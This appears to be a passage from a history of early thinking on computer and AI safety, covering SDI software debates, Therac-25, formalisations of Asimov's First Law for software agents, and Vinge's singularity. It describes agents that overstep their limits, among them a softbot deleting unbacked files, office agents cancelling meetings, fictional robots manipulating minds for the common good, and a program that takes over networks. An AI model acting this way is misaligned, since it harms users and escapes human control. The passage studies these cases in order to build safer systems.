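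In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) first explained why software is less reliable than most engineering products. Continuous functions describe the behaviour of a bridge or an amplifier, so a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. An engineer who knows how a beam behaves under 10 tonnes and under 12 can be fairly sure about 11. Software has no such continuity, so changing a single digit can send a program down another path. Programmers also cannot test every path, because a program with just 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰.

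In practice, programmers get by through trial and error. They release a program when they are finding new mistakes slowly enough, and correct the rest while people use it. Parnas argued that this approach could not work for SDI, for three reasons.

To write the program, engineers would have to know what enemy warheads and decoys looked like to the sensors, and the enemy could change both on the day of the attack. Mathematical proof would not help, because the programs that researchers had proved correct were under 500 lines long, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. A program that meets a wrong specification will still do the wrong thing.

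Nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive tests in realistic conditions. Even after such tests, military aircraft software showed faults in battle. A realistic test of SDI would have required a nuclear attack.

The Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter to repair software, and programmers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. SDI would allow no time for such repairs, because its only battle would be over before anyone could find a fault.

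Parnas wrote that AI would not solve these problems, because the builders of expert systems worked by trial and error too. They added a rule whenever they met a case that the old rules did not handle, and the resulting programs behaved unpredictably. He had read that the field's standard example of success, the program that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, had become a nightmare to maintain. Expert systems also need human experts to copy, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

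John McCarthy, who had said in 1972 that it was "too early to speculate" about the social effects of AI, became one of Parnas's sharpest opponents. In a July 1985 draft, *Computing for SDI*, he wrote that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs. In messages reprinted in the electronic newsletter *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985), he accused the critics of claiming an authority that their science did not give them, and suspected that they opposed SDI for political reasons. He said he had no position on whether SDI was feasible, though he hoped it would work, and admitted that he did not know the software engineering literature.

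Parnas answered that McCarthy had not read the essays. Parnas had claimed only that nobody could know the program worked, never that nobody could write it. This reply refutes McCarthy's argument as McCarthy had stated it, because a defence that may or may not work does not make nuclear weapons obsolete.

Martin Moore, who had written much of the software that destroys stray rockets at Cape Canaveral, had a better objection. His system could not be fully tested either, and a mistake in one direction could kill thousands of people while a mistake in the other could destroy a space shuttle, yet he considered the risk acceptably low. The comparison is limited because rockets at Cape Canaveral are not designed to deceive the safety system. Moore also argued that somebody would eventually give a computer life-and-death authority over the whole planet, and that if the best engineers refused to build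 such systems because they thought the task impossible, second-rate engineers would do it.

Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day in August 1985 with the panel that Parnas had left, reported in the newsletter that its members accepted much of Parnas's case. They agreed that existing methods could not produce the software in the official design, and that AI, automatic programming and proofs of correctness would not make it possible. They hoped instead to change the design so that each satellite could fight alone and restart a neighbour that malfunctioned. The system would then depend less on communication and could survive many failures. Some members argued that SDI did not have to work, provided that the Soviet Union thought it might. One suggestion was to put the software in orbit five or ten years before the weapons and watch how it behaved, though this would not have tested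 it in battle.

Independent satellites would reduce the damage from a broken computer but help much less with a mistaken specification, because satellites running the same program would all mistake the same decoy for a warhead. The argument about deterrence is not based on the standard that Reagan had set and Parnas was applying. The panel was also reassured because it believed that a malfunctioning system could do no worse than shoot down an innocent rocket or satellite. But in a crisis, the owner of that satellite might take its loss for the start of a war. Horning refused to say that such software was impossible, but he predicted that its builders would sacrifice reliability first, because nobody can see before deployment how unreliable the software is.

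The newsletter quoted a magazine article in which Major Simon Worden of the SDI office said that AI systems would write the software because human programmers could not, and that other AI systems would have to debug it. The United States never built the space-based defence Reagan proposed, so nobody learned whether the software would have worked.

### Launch on warning

SDI was still a plan, but a computer error could already lead to a nuclear launch. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and retaliate once there is no doubt it happened.

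Borning (1987) explains in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* why strategists considered firing missiles on warning of an attack. American and Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to threaten the other side's missiles in their silos. A country that waited might lose its land-based missiles, but if it fired early, the attacker would hit empty silos. Firing early, however, meant relying entirely on the sensors and the computers that interpreted their data. A missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and radar could confirm the satellites' warning only about halfway through. Missiles from submarines near the coast would arrive sooner. American submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack, so saving the land-based missiles was less urgent than it seemed.

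Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought that the procedures in place during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had left people enough time to check, and he did not claim that the alarms had nearly started a war. Launch on warning would remove most of that time. He thought a government would most likely use the policy only in a crisis. In that case, it would be admitting that it did not fully trust its warning system, yet it would start relying on that system when caution mattered most.

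He also saw a danger in how the two countries' systems reacted to each other. About 100 bomber crews had started their engines during the false alarm of June 1980, and Soviet observers may have noticed. The Pentagon said it had detected no increase in Soviet readiness. But when reporters asked an assistant secretary of defense whether one side's alert could set off the other's, he said he would duck the question. In calm times, officers on both sides would probably dismiss a false warning. During a war or a crisis they would be readier to believe it, and each side's precautions would look to the other like preparations for an attack. Nobody had ever tested the American and Soviet systems together on high alert, or could do so safely.

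Borning used "reliability" to mean more than keeping a computer running. On 5 October 1960, the American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, because a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. No part had broken. The system worked as specified, but the people who specified it had not thought about the moon. Borning wrote that a system can fail to meet "what we should have intended". This extends Wiener's warning that people would badly state the purpose they put into a machine, because in Borning's example they did not yet know which circumstances that purpose had to cover.

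Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London whose home town was receiving American cruise missiles, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger on 29 February 1984. CPSR gave him advice and support. Johnson argued that launch on warning left the president or his officers too little time to exercise competent judgement, so a computer error could start a war, although the Constitution gives only Congress the power to declare one. The case had reached the court of appeals by August 1985.

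### From nuclear war to hospital software

The RISKS Forum, the newsletter that carried McCarthy's and Horning's messages, did much to extend the concern beyond nuclear weapons. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, started it in August 1985 as an emailed digest that he edited. Its second issue discussed SDI alongside a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant that had injured 135 people. The plant's computer program could not yet recognise the chemical involved, and an operator misread its results. As with the moon in 1960, the program did not cover the case that arose.

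McCarthy complained that the forum covered the risks of using computers but not the risks of doing without them. Neumann agreed that inaction could be dangerous. His own issue opened with the deaths of three lobstermen in a storm that the weather service failed to predict because the government had left a weather buoy unrepaired for three months.

CPSR took its case to AI researchers at a symposium in Seattle on 12 July 1987, held around the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and planned to sell the proceedings there. Schuler (1987) posted the call for papers, *Directions and Implications of Advanced Computing*, online. Its topics included "Machine Autonomy and the Conduct of War", computerised voting, civil liberties and the future of work. Two researchers at the University of California, Irvine, taught a course that year on military computing and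 professional responsibility. They later wrote in *Computing, research, and war* that computer science departments rarely supported work on such questions, and that people who pursued them had trouble finding jobs and winning promotion.

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at Irvine who sat on the symposium's programme committee, was developing engineering methods to address the concern. In her 1986 survey of software safety, she distinguished safety from reliability. A program is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but it is safe only if it does not contribute to an accident, even when the specification is wrong or another part of the system fails. Safety engineers therefore start by listing the ways the whole system could hurt someone, then design it so that these cannot happen or do little damage.

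The Therac-25, a Canadian machine for treating cancer with radiation, became the field's standard example. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result. Earlier models had physical safety devices that blocked the beam if the machine was set up wrongly, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software for this. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds, but the software registered only part of the correction. The machine then fired a beam at the strength needed for X-rays, without the metal target that should have stood between the beam and the patient. It stopped and displayed an error number that the manual did not properly explain. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and the patient received a second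 overdose.

In a detailed investigation published in 1993, Leveson and Clark Turner reported that Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had found the same fault in the software of the previous model, the Therac-20, after the Tyler accidents. Physical safety devices on that model had kept the fault from injuring anyone. The Therac-25 contained no AI and had a person at the controls throughout, but its operators could not see what the beam was doing, and the manufacturer at first assured hospitals that an overdose was impossible. CPSR had warned of the same combination of a program that encounters an unforeseen event and people who trust it too much.

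### Superior machines and fiction in the debate

Supporters of military AI did more than its critics to promote the idea of superior machines. Cooper spoke of superintelligent computers and technology that would keep a president from making mistakes. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine would be dangerous unless it was docile, whereas Ornstein, Smith and Suchman wrote about systems with less common sense than a small child. A docile machine would not have satisfied them, because the warning computers had never disobeyed anyone. They wanted people to keep making the decision and to have enough time to do so.

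Fiction plays almost no part in their argument. It appears in their article only in a joke from the Senate hearing, where Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president because he would at least be "on line all the time". The same issue of *Computers and People* had Arthur C. Clarke on its cover, but the item about him concerned the portable computer he travelled with. SDI's nickname also came from *Star Wars*, but it mocked the idea of weapons in space and had nothing to do with machines escaping control. When Neumann listed a news item headed "Jealous Computer Zaps its Creator", about an engineer electrocuted in China, a reader complained that such a joke did not belong in a serious list of failures.

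The dates are also evidence against fiction as the cause. The discussions that led to CPSR began about two years before *WarGames* was released, and its members argued from Senate reports, DARPA's own words and their experience of writing software. The comparison with a film about a rebellious machine came later, from journalists. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* calls the Strategic Computing Program "Skynet" after the computer in *The Terminator*, a film released a year after DARPA published its plan.

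## Asimov's Three Laws as a research problem, 1983–2001

While computer scientists campaigned against military AI, a smaller and more scattered group of writers took up a problem from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, and credited him with posing it. Asimov had imagined robots with built-in rules against harming people. Between 1983 and 2001, work on how to give a real machine such rules progressed from a hobbyists' magazine to mathematical proofs.

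### Robots with safeguards

Asimov started writing robot stories in 1940, at the age of 20, because he was tired of plots like those of *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, in which creations turn on their makers. His own robots, in a passage that Waldrop (1987), in *A Question of Responsibility*, quotes, were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". Engineers put guards on dangerous tools, and Asimov and his editor, John W. Campbell, drew up three for robots:

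1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, except where this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

In the stories, the manufacturer builds these Three Laws of Robotics into every robot's "positronic brain", so that a robot is physically unable to break them. This rules out the rebellion in Čapek's play but not the literal obedience of Williamson's humanoids, whose directive to obey people and guard them from harm closely resembles the first two Laws. Many of Asimov's plots are about robots that follow the Laws with unwelcome results. Jung points out in *Our AI Overlord* that the Laws had to have flaws, because Asimov needed conflicts and loopholes to write about.

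"Runaround" (1942), the first story to state the Laws, shows a deadlock between the Second Law, which requires a robot to obey orders, and the Third, which requires it to protect itself. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. The area near the selenium pool is dangerous to the robot. The order was casual, so it has little force, and the manufacturer has strengthened Speedy's Third Law because he was expensive to build. Speedy approaches the pool until the danger outweighs the order, then retreats, and ends up circling at the distance where the two are equal. One of the engineers breaks the loop by risking his own life within Speedy's sight, which triggers the First Law's overriding requirement to protect humans.

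By the wording of the Laws, Speedy should have walked up to the pool, because self-protection gives way to any order, however casual. He circles it because his brain treats the Laws as forces of varying strength and not as a fixed ranking. Anyone who wanted to build the Laws into a machine would have to choose between these two readings. Under a fixed ranking, a robot would destroy itself to carry out a trivial errand, but if the Laws are forces, somebody has to decide how much danger should outweigh an order of a given strength.

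Asimov later noticed a problem with the First Law, which makes a robot protect the person in front of it even if humanity as a whole is at risk. In his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots therefore conclude that there must be a Zeroth Law, which takes precedence over the other three and forbids a robot to injure humanity or let humanity come to harm through inaction.

A character in the novel objects that humanity is an abstraction. A robot can see that a person is injured, but it can only estimate what is good for billions of people, and under the Zeroth Law its estimate may justify killing some of them. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) calls the rule "essentially a doomsday clause" for this reason. Asimov's robots use their new freedom gently, but one, a telepath, manipulates people's minds for the common good. The robots never rebel, yet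 people have lost control of them, and a designer who wrote the Zeroth Law into a machine would be authorising the same loss of control.

### From a hobby magazine to AI's own journal

In *An Esoteric Ethical Excursion*, published in the August 1983 issue of *Creative Computing*, a magazine for home computer users, John Lees (1983) asked how to put the First Law into a real computer. He predicted that microprocessors and dense memory chips would soon fit into a globe the size of a human brain, much as Asimov had imagined, but he could not see how to include the Laws. He thought that all existing computers had some form of the Second and Third Laws, but none had the First. Asimov could declare that a positronic brain was unstable without the First Law, whereas real circuits work well without it.

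Lees also wondered whether the Law should apply to an intelligent computer that cannot move, and whether people had any right to impose it on another intelligent being, since that would mean creating a race of slaves. He did not answer these questions but hoped that somebody would in time. His article appeared two months after *WarGames* opened, probably by coincidence. Lees named Asimov and the novelist Robert Heinlein as his inspiration and did not mention the film. The machines he described as new, such as a Hewlett-Packard pocket calculator that read magnetic cards, date from the 1970s, so he may have written the piece years earlier.

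The question reached AI researchers in 1986, when *AI Magazine*, the journal of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics" by Michael LaChat, who taught ethics at a theological school in Ohio. LaChat complained that technical experts and ethicists had largely ignored the moral questions of building an artificial person, and that only imaginative fiction had dealt with them seriously. Good had made much the same complaint about the problem of control in 1965.

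LaChat first argued that an artificial person was possible in principle. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human being by conversation, could settle whether somebody had built one. He then compared building one to a medical experiment. Doctors need the consent of the people they experiment on, and a particularly good reason if the experiment will not benefit those people. A machine that becomes a person only when the experiment succeeds cannot agree to it beforehand. LaChat also asked whether such a machine could make moral decisions. He concluded that researchers should think a great deal about ethics before trying to build one, and that this thinking would teach people about their own morality even if the project failed.

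LaChat was thus at least as concerned about people harming the machine as about the machine harming people. His comparison with medicine depends on the machine being a person, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary program that causes harm.

The science journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop avoided this limitation the following year in the same magazine. He argued that intelligent machines would embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intended it. The rules of a program that ranks patients for treatment, for instance, reflect somebody's idea of who deserves priority, even if nobody discussed it. Waldrop therefore called for a theory and practice of "machine ethics" in the spirit of Asimov's Laws. Later writers often credit him with the first use of the term, although researchers did not organise a field under that name until the 2000s.

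Waldrop also claimed that, because of Asimov, people almost never read about robots turning mindlessly on their masters any more. That may have been true of printed science fiction, but *The Terminator* had brought the plot back to cinema in 1984.

### Roger Clarke's test of the Laws

Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems specialist, published the most thorough examination of the Laws in the December 1993 and January 1994 issues of the magazine *IEEE Computer*. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) treated the stories as one long thought experiment. Asimov had set out to devise rules that would reliably control partly autonomous machines, and Clarke went through some 45 years of his fiction to see whether the rules had worked.

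Many of the failures he found come from the ambiguity of ordinary words. A man tells a robot to pull a control bar towards it "firmly", and the robot, which is far stronger than a person, bends the bar and ruins the mechanism. A robot that can read minds decides that disappointment is harm, and tells people whatever they want to hear. Whoever programs the definition of "human" can narrow it until the First Law protects only certain people.

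A robot can also obey the First Law and still help to kill someone because it does not know enough. In one of the stories, a man tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. Neither robot knows that it is taking part in a poisoning. Clarke added his own case, in which an intruder orders a robot guard to wait until somebody calls it. If the robot takes the order literally and shuts down its senses, it can no longer protect anyone.

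Clarke then asked which further rules Asimov's robots must have been following without saying so. He found that the three Laws needed at least these additions:

- a robot may not act at all unless its actions are subject to the Laws
- a robot may not help to design or build another robot that is not subject to them
- a robot must carry out the duties for which its makers programmed it
- a robot must obey the robots placed above it

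Each new rule gives the robot more words to interpret and may conflict with the others. Clarke concluded that Asimov had disproved the idea he started with, that people can reliably constrain robots by devising and applying a set of rules.

The stories are weaker evidence for this than Clarke suggested. As he acknowledged, the Laws were primarily a literary device, and an author who needs new plots will find a way for any rule to fail. The individual flaws do not depend on the fiction, however. A rule against knowingly causing harm fails if two robots divide a harmful task and neither knows that the result will be harmful. The examples mostly show that rules in everyday language fail when a machine has to interpret them, but they do not show that precise rules for a limited task would fail too.

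Clarke suggested using the content of the Laws to guide the people who design, test and maintain computer systems, rather than the robots themselves, and deciding in advance who is legally liable for damage. He argued that systems running warehouses and chemical plants were already robots in effect. He also argued that people should keep every decision that nobody could reduce to clear steps, because they can recognise when the usual approach does not apply. CPSR had made a similar argument about nuclear warnings, although Clarke started from Asimov's Laws.

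He also repeated a report that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov's *I, Robot* as a teenager. This is evidence that Asimov drew an important engineer to robotics, but not that the stories affected how Engelberger made his robots safe.

### A First Law for software agents

By the early 1990s the Laws had a more immediate use. Researchers had become excited about software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) dates the idea's arrival in practical computing to this period. At the University of Washington, Oren Etzioni, Daniel Weld and their colleagues were building "softbots", or software robots. A user asked for a result, such as getting certain memos to a colleague at another university, and the softbot worked out which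 commands would achieve it. Because a softbot acted autonomously on a real computer, it could do real damage.

Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)* (1994) begins with two hypothetical accidents. A user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up. A construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In both cases the machine achieves its goal but causes harm that the goal did not mention.

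In "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni took from Asimov the idea that an agent should put avoiding harm before obeying orders. They asked how to define harm, how an agent can avoid it with a practical amount of computation, what the agent should do when following an order would cause harm, and when it should stop people from harming themselves.

Weld and Etzioni limited what the user could say about harm to what a planner could check quickly. They rejected the obvious solution, giving the agent a numerical value for every possible state of the world and letting it choose the best plan, because the agent might have to examine every plan to find the best one. They also considered making the agent prove that each action was harmless before taking it, but such proofs would take far too long in a general logic. A simple agent that only reacts to its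 surroundings would need separate engineering for each goal and for each user's idea of harm.

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. For each available action, it has a list of what must be true beforehand and what the action changes. It usually works backwards, picking an action that would achieve the goal, treating that action's requirements as new goals, and continuing until the present state meets all the remaining requirements.

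Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint to this familiar method. The stronger is "dont-disturb". If C is a statement, such as "file f is on backup tape or still exists", then dont-disturb(C) forbids the agent to make C false for any file for which it was true at the start. Let W₀ be the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the agent's j-th action, and let θ stand for a particular choice of file. A plan of n actions satisfies the constraint if, for every θ and every j from 1 to n:

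if C is true of θ in W₀, then C is true of θ in Wⱼ.

Because of the condition "in W₀", the softbot does not have to fix violations that existed before it received an order. If a user wants all her files closed to other readers, and one is already open when she gives an order, the softbot need not close it; it only has to avoid opening others. An agent can therefore always obey the constraint by doing nothing, and no two dont-disturb constraints can contradict each other. Asimov's robots had no such guarantee, because the First Law also required them to prevent harm that was already on its way.

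The other constraint, "restore", covers mess. An agent may uncompress a file in order to read it, provided that it compresses the file again afterwards. If G is the user's goal, a plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ:

if C is true of θ in W₀, then either C is true of θ in Wₙ, the world at the end of the plan, or G itself requires C to be false of θ.

Weld and Etzioni ranked the constraints strictly. The agent refuses an order if it can carry it out only by breaking a dont-disturb constraint, but it obeys an order even if doing so leaves a mess it cannot clean up. "Runaround" had left open whether to rank such rules, and the strict ranking keeps the agent from getting stuck between an order and a constraint of equal force. Neither constraint corresponds to Asimov's Third Law, and the paper gives the agent no other reason to protect itself.

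### How the planner treats a dangerous command

Before adding an action to its plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint and calculates the circumstances in which the effect would break it. If there are any, the planner has four possible responses, which the paper names as follows:

- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage and can go ahead.
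- Confront: the effect occurs only under some condition, so the planner makes sure that the condition is false when the action takes place.
- Evade: the constraint allows an alternative, so the planner makes the alternative true.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The paper's main example is the softbot that has to free disk space. The user has given it the constraint about backup tape, which in the paper's notation is dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)), where ∨ means "or". The planner then proceeds like this:

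1. It looks for an action that frees space and considers "rm paper.tex", the Unix command that deletes a document called paper.tex.
2. The command's effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file. This makes the second half of the constraint false.
3. The whole constraint then fails if the first half is false too. The planner concludes that the command is dangerous if paper.tex is not on tape.
4. It cannot disavow the effect, because paper.tex existed at the start.
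5. It cannot confront the effect, because the command deletes the file under all conditions.
6. It can evade the effect by adding a new goal, that paper.tex be on tape. It finds an action that copies the file to tape and places it before the deletion.
7. If it cannot copy the file, it refuses the command and looks for something else to delete. If every way of freeing the space would destroy an unsaved file, the softbot refuses the user's order.

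The softbot makes backups without being told to, because its planner combines the user's goal with a statement of what must not change.

Each check takes little computing time, which grows with the number of effects of the action multiplied by the length of the constraint. The whole search may still take longer, or never end, because the constraints can rule out the short plans.

The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness, then goes through that plan and adds a clean-up goal for each thing the plan disturbs. To print a compressed file, for example, it plans to uncompress the file, print it and compress it again. If it cannot achieve a clean-up goal, it skips it and tries the next.

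This method can miss a tidy solution. If two actions would achieve the user's goal and only one of them leaves a permanent mess, the planner may choose the messy one in the first phase and never revisit that choice. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, which they attributed to people having already arranged kitchens and computers so that most actions are easy to undo.

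### What the two constraints leave out

Neither definition mentions people or injury. Harm is whatever the user has listed, and an agent that breaks no listed constraint counts as safe. A softbot with the constraint about backup tape would not delete an unsaved document, but it might switch off the mail server to save space. The paper thus moves the hardest part of Asimov's problem from the machine to the person who writes the list. Clarke's examples suggest that this person will forget something, though the consequences are smaller for a softbot than for a robot strong enough to bend steel.

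The planner also works only in an unrealistically simple world. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has all relevant information about the initial state, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has a single predictable result. On a shared computer, all three assumptions are false. If the user saves a new document a minute after asking for more disk space, the constraint does not protect it, because it did not exist at the start of the task, and the planner has no record of it.

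A strict ranking leaves no way to weigh one harm against another. A worthless draft counts for as much as a finished book, and the softbot will refuse an urgent order rather than destroy either. Weld and Etzioni also saw that some damage is a normal part of the job. They proposed telling the agent to use as little as possible of certain resources, but this brought back the problem they had tried to avoid, because the agent might have to compare every plan to find the one that used the least.

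The second half of the First Law, about harm through inaction, was harder still. Weld and Etzioni noted that computers already had a primitive form of it in the prompt that asks users to confirm they want to delete all their files. They considered extending the agent's constraints to cover other people's actions as well as its own. Such an agent might tidy up around someone who was still working, because it would not know what that person was trying to do. It might also neglect its orders and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. Williamson's humanoids show what the same policy would be like if users could not switch the agent off.

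Weld and Etzioni wanted to show what technical questions the First Law raised and to persuade others to work on them, because they thought society would reject autonomous agents that nobody could make safe. They did not claim to have found the right way to formalise the law. They cited Leveson's 1986 survey of software safety and asked how software safety was related to the safety of agents, but left the question open.

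The paper takes its title and its ranking of harm above obedience from Asimov, and it is unusually clear in crediting him as its inspiration. Its methods come from planning research, which already had techniques for detecting when one step of a plan would undo another. Earlier work on conflicting goals and "clean up plans" had anticipated both constraints. The softbots made the problem urgent. Without Asimov, the group would probably still have had to stop its programs from deleting files, but it might not have presented this as a general question about machine obedience.

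### Diana Gordon and agents that learn

The kind of softbot Weld and Etzioni described had a fixed set of actions. Diana Gordon, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, asked whether a guarantee of safety still holds when an agent changes its own plans. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), she presented her work as an answer to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms. She called an agent "Asimovian" if, after learning something new, it could check reasonably quickly that it still met its user's requirements.

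Since the First Law was too general to test, she replaced it with specific properties such as "Never delete a user's file". Her agents' plans were finite-state automata, which are diagrams of states joined by arrows, each labeled with the actions that lead from one state to the next. Each diagram allows many sequences of actions, and a property holds only if it is true of all of them. A program called a model checker can check this by searching the whole diagram. For large plans, or several agents working together, the search may take too long for an agent that has to react at once.

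Gordon's running example is a lander and two rovers on another planet. One rover collects samples far away and hands them to the other, which carries them to the lander. The designers never want the second rover to deliver anything while the lander is transmitting to Earth. They also want every delivery by the first rover to lead eventually to the lander receiving something.

She proved that some kinds of learning can never break a property that held before:

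- If the agent deletes an arrow or narrows the conditions on it, it removes possible sequences and adds none. Whatever was true of all the old sequences is true of those that remain. When the lander's transmitter breaks, for instance, the lander can delete the action of transmitting without any new check.
- If the agent moves a condition from one arrow to another without making any new state or action reachable, all properties of the form "this never happens" survive. Every action that can occur afterwards could already occur before.

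The second kind of change can break a guarantee that something will eventually happen. A rover that learns to stay where it is does nothing forbidden, but it may never deliver its samples. Adding an arrow, or widening the conditions on one, can break either kind of property, because it may allow a sequence nobody has checked. For these cases Gordon designed methods that recheck only what the change could have affected. In her experiments, one of them was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan.

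These proofs are valid, but only for the diagram, so the guarantee does not cover anything that matters on the planet but is missing from the diagram. Parnas had made the same point about proofs for missile defence software. A plan that allows no actions also satisfies every property, so Gordon noted that the agent must check separately that its plan is still useful. Her results still showed designers that, with any plan of this type, an agent can safely learn to do less but must recheck its plan when it learns to do more.

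### Pynadath and Tambe's office agents

David Pynadath and Milind Tambe, at the University of Southern California, studied agents that cannot predict the effects of their actions with certainty. Their research group used a system called Electric Elves, which gave each member a software agent that could reschedule meetings, help choose speakers and keep track of where people were. The agents made mistakes that a colleague would not have made. One cancelled a meeting with the director of the division because it had generalised too far from its training examples, and another postponed a meeting almost fifty times, five minutes at a time.

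The usual remedy was adjustable autonomy. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, by Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, describes this as agents varying their own autonomy by handing decisions to people in key situations. For instance, an agent might ask its user whether to cancel a meeting, and decide for itself if the user did not answer. But the agent decided when to ask, and it might judge wrongly. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, which they subtitled a response to the call to arms, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) argued that people would want guarantees that did not depend on the agent's own idea of the best arrangement.

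Pynadath and Tambe's agents chose actions by solving a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a situation in which every action has several possible results, each with a known probability and a value. A standard algorithm works out which action has the highest expected value in each state. Pynadath and Tambe added four types of safety constraint, which forbade or required particular actions or states, and changed the algorithm so that the constraints took priority over expected value. For example, a constraint could forbid an agent to cancel a certain meeting, however much time cancelling it seemed to save. They proved that the new algorithm enforced the constraints correctly and reported results from agents in use.

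This removed one of the assumptions that Weld and Etzioni had hoped to weaken, that every action has a single predictable result. The agent still needs the right probabilities, however, and somebody still has to think of the constraint before the accident. Rules that require behaviour can also conflict with rules that forbid states, a difficulty that dont-disturb had avoided. If a user forbids a state and requires an action that leads to it, no plan obeys both rules.

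Weld and Etzioni's call to arms drew at least two direct responses in seven years, both from researchers who already had their own agents to control. A volume on safety and security in multi-agent systems reprinted their paper in 2009, seven years before machine learning researchers described the same problem under the name "side effects".

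## Vernor Vinge's singularity, from novels to a NASA conference, 1981–2000

Weld and Etzioni wrote their two constraints for programs that know far less than their users. The year before they published them, Vernor Vinge told a conference in Ohio that built-in rules would be little help with machines much cleverer than people, and that such machines were probably less than forty years away. Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also wrote prizewinning science fiction, had reached this conclusion partly because he had been unable to write a particular story.

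### From a rejected story to the singularity

In "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), the first story Vinge sold, scientists link a chimpanzee's brain to a computer. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first person to receive the same treatment, but he once tried something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, the editor who had helped Asimov draw up the Three Laws. In a note reproduced in the online article *Vinge's Law*, Vinge recalled that Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

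Campbell advised authors to keep superhuman characters offstage because authors cannot write convincing thoughts for a character much cleverer than themselves. Vinge had extrapolated a technology step by step, and beyond a certain step he could no longer say anything about the world it led to. He reasoned that if superhuman minds ever existed outside fiction, forecasters would get stuck at the same point as novelists.

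That inference goes too far, because a novelist has to know what happens in every scene, while a forecaster often needs less detail. *Vinge's Law* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as it did, but a spectator who can't predict any of them can still expect it to win. Predicting the outcome matters more for safety than predicting each move.

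Vinge's best-known early story is the novella "True Names" (1981). The government catches a computer vandal called Mr Slippery and forces him to hunt for the Mailman, who is taking over the world's networks. The Mailman turns out to be a program that government researchers wrote to protect computer systems. They abandoned the project but left a copy behind, and it kept growing. It answers messages only after long delays because the computers are too weak to run it at human speed. Unlike the officials in *Colossus* and *WarGames*, nobody in "True Names" deliberately puts a computer in charge.

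In *True Risks?*, the historian Janet Abbate writes that the novella inspired a generation of computer scientists and made them think in new ways about life online. Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, adds that many internet veterans credited it with shaping their ideas about internet policy, and that it raised the issues of privacy, anonymity and multiple identities. Neither writer mentions a reader who began working on controlling AI because of the Mailman.

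In 1982 Vinge sat on a panel at an AI conference with two other novelists and Marvin Minsky, the co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. He told Lightspeed in an interview that he probably first used the word "singularity" there, to describe what would follow superhuman intelligence. He had black holes in mind, because very little information can get out of one. He also said that Mark Twain could understand the twenty-first century within a day or two of arriving in it, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

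Vinge first used the term "singularity" in print in a short essay in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reproduces the main passage. Vinge wrote that the singularity already haunted science fiction writers. He complained that an author needed a nuclear war to hold back progress in a story set more than a century ahead.

His own novels avoid the problem in different ways. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people seal themselves in bubbles where no time passes. They come out to find the Earth empty, and cannot tell whether everyone else died or became something greater. Vinge keeps the superhumans out of view, as Campbell had advised. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superhuman intelligence is impossible in some parts of the galaxy, an assumption Vinge cheerfully called magical.

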